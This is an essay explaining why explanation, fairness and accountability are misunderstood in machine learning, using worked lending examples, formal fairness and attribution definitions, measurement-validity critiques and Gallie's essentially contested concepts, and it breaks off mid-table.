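# Why explanation, fairness and accountability are misunderstood in machine learning

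## The terms and how people come to talk past each other

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use the resulting models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or bail. Debates about these uses center on four terms. Interpretability concerns whether a person can follow how a model works. Explanation concerns the reasons someone can give for the model's output. Fairness concerns whether people and groups are treated as they should be, and accountability concerns who has to answer for the result.

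Most people would accept descriptions as loose as these, but they start to disagree when someone has to write a law, build the software or decide whether a particular system meets the standard. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) compared the uses of "fairness" in law, philosophy, social science and computer science, and found that people used the same words for very different ideas. Knowing what a model does with a person's data helps explain how that happens.

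### From data to a decision

In lending, for example, a bank holds records of past borrowers. Each record contains facts the bank knew when the person applied (income, debts, missed payments) and the outcome, which is whether the person repaid or defaulted. A learning procedure searches for patterns that connect the facts to the outcome. The resulting model turns a new applicant's facts into a score, which in this case estimates the chance of default. In *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, the ideal score is the frequency of the outcome among people with the same combination of facts. In symbols, it is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the facts and Y = 1 means default. Real models only approximate this score, because no bank has records of enough borrowers with every combination of facts.

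To turn a score into a decision, the bank has to pick a threshold and refuse everyone who scores above it. The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If turning away a good borrower costs as much as lending to a bad one, the cheapest threshold is 1/2. If a default costs the bank four times as much as a lost customer, refusing an applicant with a chance p of defaulting is cheaper whenever 4p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 0.2. Somebody at the bank chose that four-to-one ratio, which the data don't determine, and a borrower might have chosen a different one.

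Now take an invented group of 1,000 applicants. The model flags those who score above the threshold, and the bank refuses them. Suppose also that someone knows how all 1,000 would have behaved. (A real bank does not, since the people it refuses never get the chance to repay.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Would repay | 80 | 720 | 800 |
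| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group who have the outcome the model is meant to predict (200 of 1,000, or 20%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags (80 of 800, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model does not flag (40 of 200, or 20%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (160 of 240, or two in three).

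Two of these figures count the same 80 people, who would have repaid but were refused. They make up one in ten of the applicants who would repay and one in three of those refused. An applicant considering the risk of being wrongly refused and a manager reviewing the refusals could easily disagree about how often the model goes wrong, even though both are right about it.

The meaning of "positive" can also reverse between settings, which *Classification* lists as a frequent source of confusion. In lending, the positive outcome is usually default, so a false positive hurts the applicant. In hiring, "positive" tends to mean acceptance, so a false negative is the missed opportunity.

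### Fairness between groups

Criteria of group fairness compare such numbers across groups. Add a second invented group, also of 1,000 people, in which only 100 would default.

- Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of each group. It flagged 240 people in the first group, so it must flag 240 in the second.
- Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, means the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group. In the second group the model must flag 80 of the 100 who would default and 90 of the 900 who would repay, 170 people in all.
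- Predictive parity means the same positive predictive value in each group. Two in three of the people flagged in the second group must be people who would default, however many that comes to.
- Calibration within groups applies to the score, before the bank draws its threshold. Among people with a score of 0.3, the same fraction must default in every group. (The textbook version is stricter, and requires that fraction to be 30%.)

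So for the same 1,000 people, one criterion requires 240 refusals and another requires 170. Whether a useful model can meet several of the criteria at once depends on the base rates.

Each criterion also leaves much unspecified. Mulligan and colleagues describe a model that accepts 80% of men and then, at random, 80% of women. It satisfies demographic parity without using any information about the individual women. A calibrated score of 0.3 describes everyone who received it as a group, so the bank can't tell from it which of them will default.

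Deleting the column for sex or race does not ensure that a model is fair. Many other columns correlate slightly with the deleted one, and a model can combine them to infer it. A single visit to Pinterest was weak evidence that an American user was a woman, but a model can guess a user's sex fairly accurately from a whole browsing history containing many such hints.

The names of fairness measures are less consistent than their formulas. Demographic parity is also called statistical parity, group fairness and disparate impact. Disparate impact is also a term in US discrimination law, where it comes with a defence for legitimate business needs that the formula does not include. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" and wrote a catalogue to make them more consistent.

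### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who scored 0.35.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its outputs. For example, a bank could use a short decision tree that checks whether an applicant's debts exceed 40% of income, then whether the applicant has missed a payment, and refuses the loan if both are true. If the bank's model is too complicated to follow, the bank can offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training.

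Feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The applicant might learn that the model starts from a baseline of 0.20, that her debts added 0.12 and a missed payment 0.08, and that long employment subtracted 0.05. The software tool SHAP presents results in roughly this way. A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the output. For example, with debts of $9,000 instead of $14,000, she would have scored below 0.2 and got the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) examines such statements under European data protection law as a way to understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one next time.

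An explanation that serves one of those uses may serve another poorly. The sentence about $9,000 gives the applicant something to do, but it helps much less if she wants to argue that the bank should not have counted the missed payment at all.

### What the 2018 tutorial argued

Kroll, Kohli and Mulligan (2018) presented *Common Pitfalls for Studying the Human Side of Machine Learning* in December 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They told the machine-learning researchers in the audience that they were borrowing rich concepts with long histories and getting them wrong.

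Part of the complaint was about definitions. Computer scientists have produced many for each term. Several capture a natural intuition, but none captures everything other people mean by the word, and some of the defined properties conflict with each other. One of Kroll and colleagues' slides reads "Definitions are unhelpful (but you still need them)". This fairly describes the position of anyone writing code, because a program has to compute something definite even when the people it affects would not agree on what that should be.

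The speakers also disputed the assumption that an explanation automatically makes a model's output easier to understand. In the abstract that NeurIPS published, they wrote that this is "hardly if ever the case". Their slides draw on work by Tim Miller, who surveyed social science research on explanation and described explanations as contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they want the part of the answer that matters to them. Packt Hub (2018), a trade publication that covered the talk, gave the example of a toaster. One person is satisfied with "It's broken", another wants to know which part failed, and a third wants to know how the factory let it through. A list of forty attributions may satisfy none of them. But "hardly if ever" is a claim about people's understanding, so it takes experiments with users to establish how often it is true.

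They objected that researchers define fairness as a statistical property of a model's outputs and so ignore procedure. Law and public policy put great weight on how a decision is made, including whether the person gets notice, a hearing and a chance to correct errors. Two banks could have identical outcomes for every applicant, yet one lets people see their file and dispute a wrongly recorded missed payment, while the other tells them nothing. Both banks would score the same on every group criterion defined above.

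The audience then worked through a case. A company uses social media data to rate babysitters from 1 to 5, predicting whether they are likely to abuse drugs or be aggressive or disrespectful. Candidates must opt in when a prospective employer asks them to. The product was real, and *The Washington Post* had written about it the month before. Kroll and colleagues asked what would make this system fair, and whether explaining the ratings would deal with people's concerns. Explanation alone seems unlikely to do so. A sitter might learn which old posts had lowered her rating, but she would not know whether old posts predict anything about how she looks after children. Her consent would also still mean little if refusing meant losing the job.

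### Three kinds of disagreement

According to the tutorial's slides, a good deal of needless argument arises because people use the same words for different things. They do this constantly, but it explains some disputes better than others.

People can seem to disagree when they are using one word for two concepts. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* borrows an example from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does in the sense that he passes north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense that he passes behind it. Once the speakers separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers's test for such disputes is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state something they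 disagree on.

"Interpretability" often fails the test. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) sets out the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's definition, in which an interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with knowledge of the field, while explanation means a second model built to account for an opaque one. He instead uses "interpretation" for relating an output to its purpose and the user's goals, and "explanation" for describing the mechanism that produced it. A car's warning light comes on because the software detected irregular fuel flow (explanation), and it means that the driver should see a mechanic (interpretation). The short decision tree from the lending example is a good example of interpretability in Rudin's sense. In Broniatowski's sense, it supplies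 an explanation but may leave the applicant without an interpretation. If they dropped both words, Rudin and Broniatowski could agree that the tree shows its rule and that a reader may still not know what it means for them.

This confusion persists. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 interviewees from industry and academia treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. The sample is small, but literature surveys show similar confusion. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes the lack of consensus on technical definitions and then uses the two terms loosely itself, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found researchers using the key terms with varying meanings.

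People in different disciplines also use different terms for related ideas, which keeps them from discussing those ideas with each other. The experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) knew about appeals and legal redress, but some had never heard of "contestability", the word designers use for building systems that people can challenge. One said that "the different disciplines are not talking to each other".

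Other disputes are only partly about words. In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned one of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, blamed the training data, and a bitter public argument with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru followed. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, traces much of the bitterness to two ambiguous words. "Bias" can be a technical term in statistics or an accusation of unfair discrimination. An "algorithm" can be a set of mathematical steps, which it sounds silly to call prejudiced, or a whole system of software, staff and rules, which can obviously discriminate. Mulligan and colleagues found the same split between computer science textbooks and communications scholars, and they link it to the unit of analysis, meaning whether people are judging a score, a model, a decision process or an institution.

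Even if people stopped using both words, they could still disagree about whether better data would always fix the problem. Stinson's counterexample comes from Toronto, where school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The case shows that a neutral-looking rule can disadvantage a group even when every entry in the data is correct. Alphabetical order is not machine learning, however, and the case does not show that LeCun was mistaken about the photographs.

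Chalmers adds that some arguments about words are worth having. For example, US credit rules require lenders to state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, so what counts as a reason determines what lenders must tell applicants.

People can agree on what they want to know but disagree about how to measure it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) point out that models often use things nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or the risk of reoffending, which have to be inferred from things that leave a record. Even a simple quantity like monthly income can be measured badly. The British benefits system Universal Credit measured claimants' monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and the system cut their benefit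 accordingly. The pay dates are enough to show that the measurement was wrong, even though nobody had an unusual idea of what monthly income is.

Philosophers call a concept essentially contested when its users agree on its general meaning but disagree about how to apply it correctly, and that disagreement is part of using the concept. One example is equal protection of the laws. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the US Supreme Court's 2003 case on law school admissions, the majority held that equal protection permits the school to consider race, while Justice Thomas argued that it forbids this. Both sides were reading the same clause and understood what the other meant by it.

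Jacobs and Wallach argue that the best-known dispute over fairness in machine learning is about what fairness means, although it looks like a dispute about measurement. In that dispute, journalists objected to the unequal error rates of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and the vendor answered that it had predictive parity. Chalmers's test, which removes the disputed word to see whether the disagreement remains, supports Jacobs and Wallach's reading. Without the word "fair", one side still wants people who will not reoffend to run the same risk of being wrongly flagged whatever their race, while the other wants a flag to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. A court could not decide which to prefer by collecting more data on defendants.

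People disagree about how much of the trouble is of each kind, and there are three broad views. The first is that the terms can be defined and measured, and that sharper definitions and better tests will clear up most of the confusion. The second is that the terms are contested, and that institutions such as courts, legislatures and the professions have the authority to decide what the terms require. The third is that people should replace the terms with the purposes behind them. Instead of asking whether a model is explainable, for example, they would ask whether a rejected applicant can find the error in her file.

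## The view that the terms can be defined and measured

A bank's promise to treat applicants fairly can't be checked until the bank defines what it means by fair. If it promises equal error rates, an auditor with the right records can work out whether it kept its word, and an engineer can build the requirement into the model. Exact definitions also reveal conflicts between requirements. Researchers needed them to prove that several criteria for fairness between groups cannot all be met when base rates differ. Most people would agree that a model should be fair to every group in every respect without noticing this conflict.

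Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that researchers had formalised fairness and privacy, and that rigorous work on both had flourished as a result. Work on interpretability, they complained, still relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". (Accountability has formal definitions too, but they raise a separate question about whether anyone has to understand the model.)

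### Similar treatment for similar people

Group criteria allow some strange behaviour. A lender that dislikes a minority could satisfy demographic parity by approving the members least likely to repay, and later cite their defaults as a reason to avoid the whole group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used cases like this to argue that a statistic about groups does not protect the individuals in them. They proposed individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment:

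D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and d(x, y) is a distance from 0 to 1 that represents how different they are for the purposes of the decision. M(x) gives applicant x's probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two applicants' probabilities of approval. So if two applicants are at distance 0.1 and the bank approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

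The formula uses probabilities because sharp cutoffs violate it. A bank that refuses everyone with a score above 0.2 approves an applicant at 0.199 and refuses one at 0.201. Their chances of approval are 1 and 0, which the formula permits only if they are as different as two people can be. To comply, the bank would have to let the chance of approval fall gradually as the score rises. Applicants may object to being refused by chance, which the formula does not take into account.

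A bank could also comply by giving everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore add the bank's losses to the problem and look for the policy that minimizes them while satisfying the inequality for every pair of applicants. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The bank can still pursue its own interests within the constraint, and an outsider can use the same inequality to certify a model or detect a violation.

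They also proved that individual fairness produces demographic parity when the two groups are close together under d. They measured closeness by the earthmover distance, which is roughly how far the members of one group would have to move, on average, for that group to look like the other. If the groups are far apart, a bank that wants parity has to treat some similar people from different groups differently, though it can still treat similar people within each group similarly.

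All of this depends on d, and the formula does not determine which applicants are alike. For example, it does not determine whether a recent immigrant with a short credit history is similar to a 19-year-old with one. Dwork and colleagues called justifying access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also pointed out that lenders already use something like it, the credit score. Jacobs and Wallach replied that similarity is itself contested, and that Dwork and colleagues' description of the measure "as agreed upon by society" makes the agreement sound easier than it is.

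*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) requires similar treatment only for similar subpopulations, a weaker condition that a learning procedure can meet with a small number of random samples from the measure. A regulator could perhaps ask a panel to judge some pairs of applicants instead of all pairs. That would cost less, but it wouldn't help if the panel members disagreed.

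### What would have happened otherwise

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, started from a different intuition. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. A is the protected attribute, such as race, X stands for the other recorded facts, and U stands for background causes that nobody recorded. The subscript marks the group to which the calculation assigns the person. Changing the entry for race and running the model again is not enough, because race may have influenced the other entries as well.

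"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, for reasons unrelated to how they drive. In an invented numerical version, a driver's taste for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A driver from that race with X = 3 therefore has U = 2.

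1. Infer the background cause from what is known: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change her race in the equations, so that A = 0.
3. Recompute what follows from it. Her taste for red would have been 2.

An insurer that prices on X alone would have charged her less if she had been of another race, so its price is unfair. An insurer that prices on X − A charges her for an aggressiveness of 2 whatever her race. It needs to know her race to do this, so in this example deleting the race column creates the unfairness.

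Kusner and colleagues tried the method on data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam, race and sex. An ordinary model that used all the data had a typical error of 0.873, and leaving out race and sex raised it to 0.894. One counterfactually fair model inferred each student's hidden "knowledge" and predicted only from that, with an error of 0.929. Another used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict, which requires stronger assumptions, and had an error of 0.918. The fair models' errors were therefore about 5 or 6% larger than the ordinary model's. It is hard to judge how much accuracy was really lost, because the researchers believed that the first-year grades were biased too, and a fair prediction should sometimes differ from a biased grade.

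The weak point is the causal model. Kusner and colleagues say its assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to compare and what makes one of them close to ours. Once that choice is made, checking can become mechanical. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) develops formal tools for this checking, including for cases where a person of another gender would probably have had a different income as well.

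### Dividing the credit among inputs

The best-known formal result for explanation comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered how the members of a coalition should divide what they earn together, and showed that only one division satisfies a few reasonable conditions. Neyman (1989) lists a standard set of such conditions in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole. Symmetry means that interchangeable players get equal shares. The null player condition means that someone who never adds anything gets nothing. Additivity means that a player's share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each.

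Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's inputs as the players and its output as the earnings. This is the basis of SHAP, the attribution tool from the lending example. With n inputs, the credit due to input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the formula reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what input i adds when its turn comes.

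The bank's short decision tree refuses applicants who have both high debts and a missed payment. Refusal counts as 1 and approval as 0, and any input not yet revealed is treated as harmless. For an applicant with both problems, revealing the debts first adds 0, and the missed payment then adds 1. In the other order, the missed payment adds 0 and the debts add 1. Each input averages ½, so each gets half the credit for the refusal.

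Lundberg and Lee used slightly different conditions. Local accuracy requires the credits to add up to the output, and missingness gives no credit to an absent input. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit does not fall. They stated that only Shapley values meet all three conditions, so any rival method that assigns credits in this additive way must violate at least one. This result supports the use of formal definitions, because an informal standard could hardly have ruled out a whole class of rivals. However, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) pointed out that Lundberg and Lee had left part of their statement undefined and had not proved the uniqueness claim.

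The theorem does not determine what v should be. The example above treated an unrevealed input as harmless, whereas SHAP averages over the values the input might take. Suppose half of all applicants have high debts and one in ten has missed a payment, with no link between the two. The chance of refusal is then 0.05 before anything is revealed, 0.1 once the high debts are known, 0.5 if only the missed payment is known, and 1 with both. The debts add 0.05 if revealed first and 0.5 if revealed second, an average of 0.275. The missed payment averages 0.675. The tree and the applicant are the same as before, but the missed payment now gets more than twice as much credit as the debts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that the uniqueness result holds only once v is fixed. It is a separate question whether attributions faithfully describe what a model did.

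### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

Shapley's conditions concern the model and leave out the person reading the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim define a system as interpretable if its workings can be put in terms that people understand. Since no formula can show that people understand something, they asked what evidence would show it.

In their account, people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. Sorting mail by postal code needs no explanation, because engineers have studied the problem well and can measure the errors. A lender, however, may want a model that does not discriminate but be unable to list every form discrimination could take. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, which an engineer can measure.

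They sorted the possible evidence by how closely it resembles real use:

- Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. Researchers might test whether doctors diagnose patients better with the explanation, and compare it with explanations that other people wrote.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, which lay people can do. Participants might see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
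- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers score explanations on a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs they mention.

Evaluating interpretability without human subjects relies on earlier studies of people. A bank can count the questions in its decision tree in a minute, but the count is evidence of interpretability only if someone has shown that people understand shorter trees better, preferably in a task like checking a refused application. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could use it to learn which proxies work for which tasks, though Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that filling it would be expensive.

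### Two defences from 2026

Nine years later, in *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined the field's progress and urged researchers to put foundations before ad-hoc methods. They collected 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. They say the papers date from 2023 and 2024, although their detailed results include ICLR 2025. As a check, they asked the same questions about smaller sets of 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference.

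| Share of papers that claimed to | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| propose a new method as the main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| test whether explanations match the model | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| propose a new evaluation metric | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| define interpretability or explainability formally | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| run a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

About 20% of the papers in the main set emphasised theory, but the theory usually concerned something peripheral to explanation. The 11% figures are rough. The researchers answered 25 of the questions by hand and agreed with the language model on 22 of them (88%), and a 12% error rate is as large as the figures themselves. Only a far higher error rate would overturn the contrast between 77% and 11%.

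They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. The main results leave out nine more who had used only interpretable models. Of the 34, 24 worked in academia and six in industry. Their main aims were to understand patterns in data (20), increase trust (20) and debug models (18), while just three mentioned complying with regulations. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, but its 24 users named 16 different techniques. Asked why they chose a particular method, 18 respondents said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only ten cited rigorous research behind it.

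To check the explanations, 15 had compared them with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks, 12 had used a quantitative metric and four had done a user study. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Thirteen had difficulty fitting the methods into existing work, nine couldn't tell how to set the parameters and eight didn't know which method to choose.

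Yet 15 said the methods had helped significantly, and another 11 said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misread. Someone who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one would also struggle to judge how much it helped.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could succeed ahead of its theory because everyone could see predictions improving on shared benchmarks, while explainability has no comparable measure. They want researchers to state what a method explains and to whom, in terms that an experiment could refute, though not necessarily in mathematics. They also want researchers to treat an automated score as a hypothesis about what helps people until someone has tested it on a real task. Their favourite example is counterfactual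 explanations, which have a clear objective: find the smallest change to the input that would change the model's output.

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that explanations can be compared with a correct answer, the true causal model of the system. Many people blame the disorder in the field on the lack of such an answer. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions about the data, the model and its decisions. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, while "How can I change my loan rejection?" concerns one decision. Much confusion comes from answering one kind of question with a method built for another.

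He then offers two theorems. The first is that someone with the true causal model can answer all six questions correctly, under standard assumptions such as no hidden common causes. The second is that anyone using a different causal model will get at least one answer wrong. Most of the second theorem's conclusion is already in its premises, because Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true model gives and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. He anticipates the charge of tautology and compares his standard to the best possible classifier, which statisticians define so that they can measure how far real classifiers fall short.

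That standard is hard to approach because the data required can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and even unlimited observations often leave several causal models equally possible. Karimi accepts that the causal detail required depends on the user's purpose, and that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or anomalies. He also discusses the worry that people reason about objects, forces and what a reasonable person would have done, which his equations represent poorly.

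### When a precise formula measures the wrong thing

The main objection to the programme comes from measurement theory, the study of how numbers relate to the things they are supposed to measure. A measurement has construct validity if it captures the concept it is said to measure, and an exact formula can lack it. Jacobs and Wallach apply this to COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". But police arrest some people who have done nothing, and many crimes lead to no arrest.

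Suppose that in each of two districts, 300 of 1,000 released defendants commit a new offence within two years. Police patrol one district heavily and arrest 200 of the 300 reoffenders there, but they arrest only 100 in the other, so the recorded base rates are 20% and 10%. A tool that predicts re-arrest accurately will rate defendants in the first district as twice as risky on average. It can still satisfy calibration within groups, because defendants with the same score are re-arrested equally often in both districts. An auditor who has only the arrest records will find nothing wrong, although defendants in the two districts reoffended at the same rate.

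Defenders of formal methods can reply that validity is testable too, and Jacobs and Wallach provide many of the tests. A basic one is to measure the same thing twice. They describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. We can tell from this change that something is wrong with the measure, even without a theory of good teaching.

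Another test compares a score with something it should predict but that the model did not use. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care with models that predict future costs, assuming that the patients who cost the most need the most care. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach discuss, checked one such model against patients' actual health. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, a lower share than the country's racial health disparities would suggest. Patients with less access to care had cost less even though they needed just as much of it. Because the developers had made their assumption explicit, outsiders could test it and show that it was wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies these checks to language models that evaluate other models' output.

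The reply is weaker for re-arrest. Obermeyer and colleagues could use health records as a second measure of patients' needs, but researchers have no comparably good record of who commits crimes. They could ask people about their own offences, but some would lie. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing COMPAS with rival tools would give false reassurance if the rivals also rely on arrests, because the scores would agree.

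They also treat validity as a matter of degree and include in it the consequences of using a measurement. A statistician can estimate how many people would stay in jail under a given risk score, and how that number differs by race. On their account, validity also depends on whether those consequences are acceptable, which statisticians have no special authority to decide.

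## The view that the terms are contested and belong to institutions

On the second view, it is the job of institutions such as courts, legislatures and the professions to decide whether the effects of using a measurement are acceptable. Supporters of this view make two claims. The first is that people who fully understand the word "fairness" will still disagree about how to apply it, so no definition will end the argument. The second is that the word describes a whole decision process in its setting, not a score or a model. Someone can hold either claim without the other. For example, a judge might believe that fairness has one correct definition and still think that it applies to courts and not to software.

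### Gallie's endless disputes

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) contrasted two arguments about a painting. People who disagree about whether it is in oils or tempera still agree on what would make it an oil painting. But they may disagree about whether it is a work of art because they don't share an idea of what a work of art is, and then learning more about the paint won't help them agree.

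To show how such an argument could be endless and still reasonable, he invented a sport. Teams bowl at something like skittles, without points, referees or a final, and the champions are whoever plays the game best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin. Each team's supporters call their own team the champions and try to persuade everyone else. They may admit that another team currently has the most supporters, but not that it plays best.

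Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The concept expresses approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
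6. All sides derive their use from an exemplar whose authority they accept, such as an earlier team that showed everyone how to play.
7. It is plausible that competition between the uses develops the achievement as well as circumstances allow.

Gallie's first five conditions define a contested concept. He added the last two to separate such concepts from confusions like the one about the man and the squirrel.

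Fairness easily meets the first four conditions. Gallie did not discuss it directly, but one of his examples was social justice, and he found two popular descriptions of it. In one, individuals get what they have earned. In the other, people cooperate and share the results so that everyone who takes part can live a worthwhile life. He thought any serious morality includes both, and pointed out that we encourage children sometimes to show their worth and sometimes to help the family.

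The fifth condition is harder to meet. A programmer who thinks "fair" simply means equal error rates, and has never come across another use, does not meet it. People who argue about whether a model is fair without realizing that they mean different things by the word are not yet having the kind of dispute Gallie described. That dispute begins only if they learn what the others mean and still disagree.

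It is also unclear whether everyone who uses the word "fairness" accepts the same exemplar. Mulligan and colleagues offer "one person, one vote" as a possible prototype, but a lender's idea of a fair price has little to do with voting. Gallie was lenient on this point, allowing that art has several independent traditions and saying that none of his examples fitted his conditions perfectly. It is reasonable to call fairness essentially contested, but that is partly a judgement about how the disputes have gone, because the seventh condition depends on their results. The argument over COMPAS was followed by proofs that the two sides' criteria conflict, so people learned something from that competition. But Gallie accepted that competition can also frustrate the activity that people are arguing about, or do too much harm, and he wondered whether rival uses of "democracy" would do more to inflame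 conflicts than to improve democracy.

### One shortlist in four fields

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for 100 trainee manager jobs. It trains a model on records of past promotions and uses it to choose 300 applicants to interview. Specialists from the four fields that Mulligan and colleagues compared would examine this shortlist differently.

Philosophers disagree among themselves. Some would ask whether the people doing the hiring have good character, others whether the chain is following rules it would want every employer to follow, and others whether the shortlist does more good than harm overall. John Rawls asked which arrangements people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Luck egalitarians want results to depend on people's choices rather than on circumstances they can't control, such as a parent's illness. Anderson objected that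 political fairness should aim to end the oppression that people impose on each other, not to compensate for bad luck. Broome explained why lotteries seem fair, and on that reasoning the chain might choose some of the names by lottery.

Lawyers would want to know why the chain rejected someone and how it reached the decision, as well as who got the interviews. Social scientists would look at how the records came about, since past promotions depended on who had the chance to impress a manager. Many of them also object to treating race as an entry in a table, because race is a product of how a society classifies and treats people. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) similarly warns that computer scientists can group sexism and anti-Black racism together under "group fairness" even though different laws and social processes have reinforced them.

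Even mathematicians have several definitions of fairness, and not only for machine learning. In fair division, for example, two people can share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ana cares only about chocolate, while Ben likes both equally. Ana cuts it into one piece with half the chocolate and another with the rest of the chocolate and all the vanilla. Ben takes the larger piece. The division is envy-free, because neither prefers the other's piece, and proportional, because each gets at least half the cake's value by their own standards. But it is not equitable, because Ana's piece is worth half the cake to her and Ben's is worth three quarters of it to him. Mulligan and colleagues also cite research by Lee and Baykal, who found that people may prefer an allocation they have negotiated to one that is mathematically optimal,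 perhaps because they are bad at expressing what they want in numbers or because they value having a say.

Mulligan and colleagues made a list of questions, which they call an analytic, so that people could see where their ideas of fairness differ. They did not try to choose between those ideas. The table applies the analytic's six dimensions to the supermarket's shortlist, with invented answers from the head of recruitment and from a rejected applicant who spent five years looking after her father.

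| Dimension | What it asks | Head of recruitment | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
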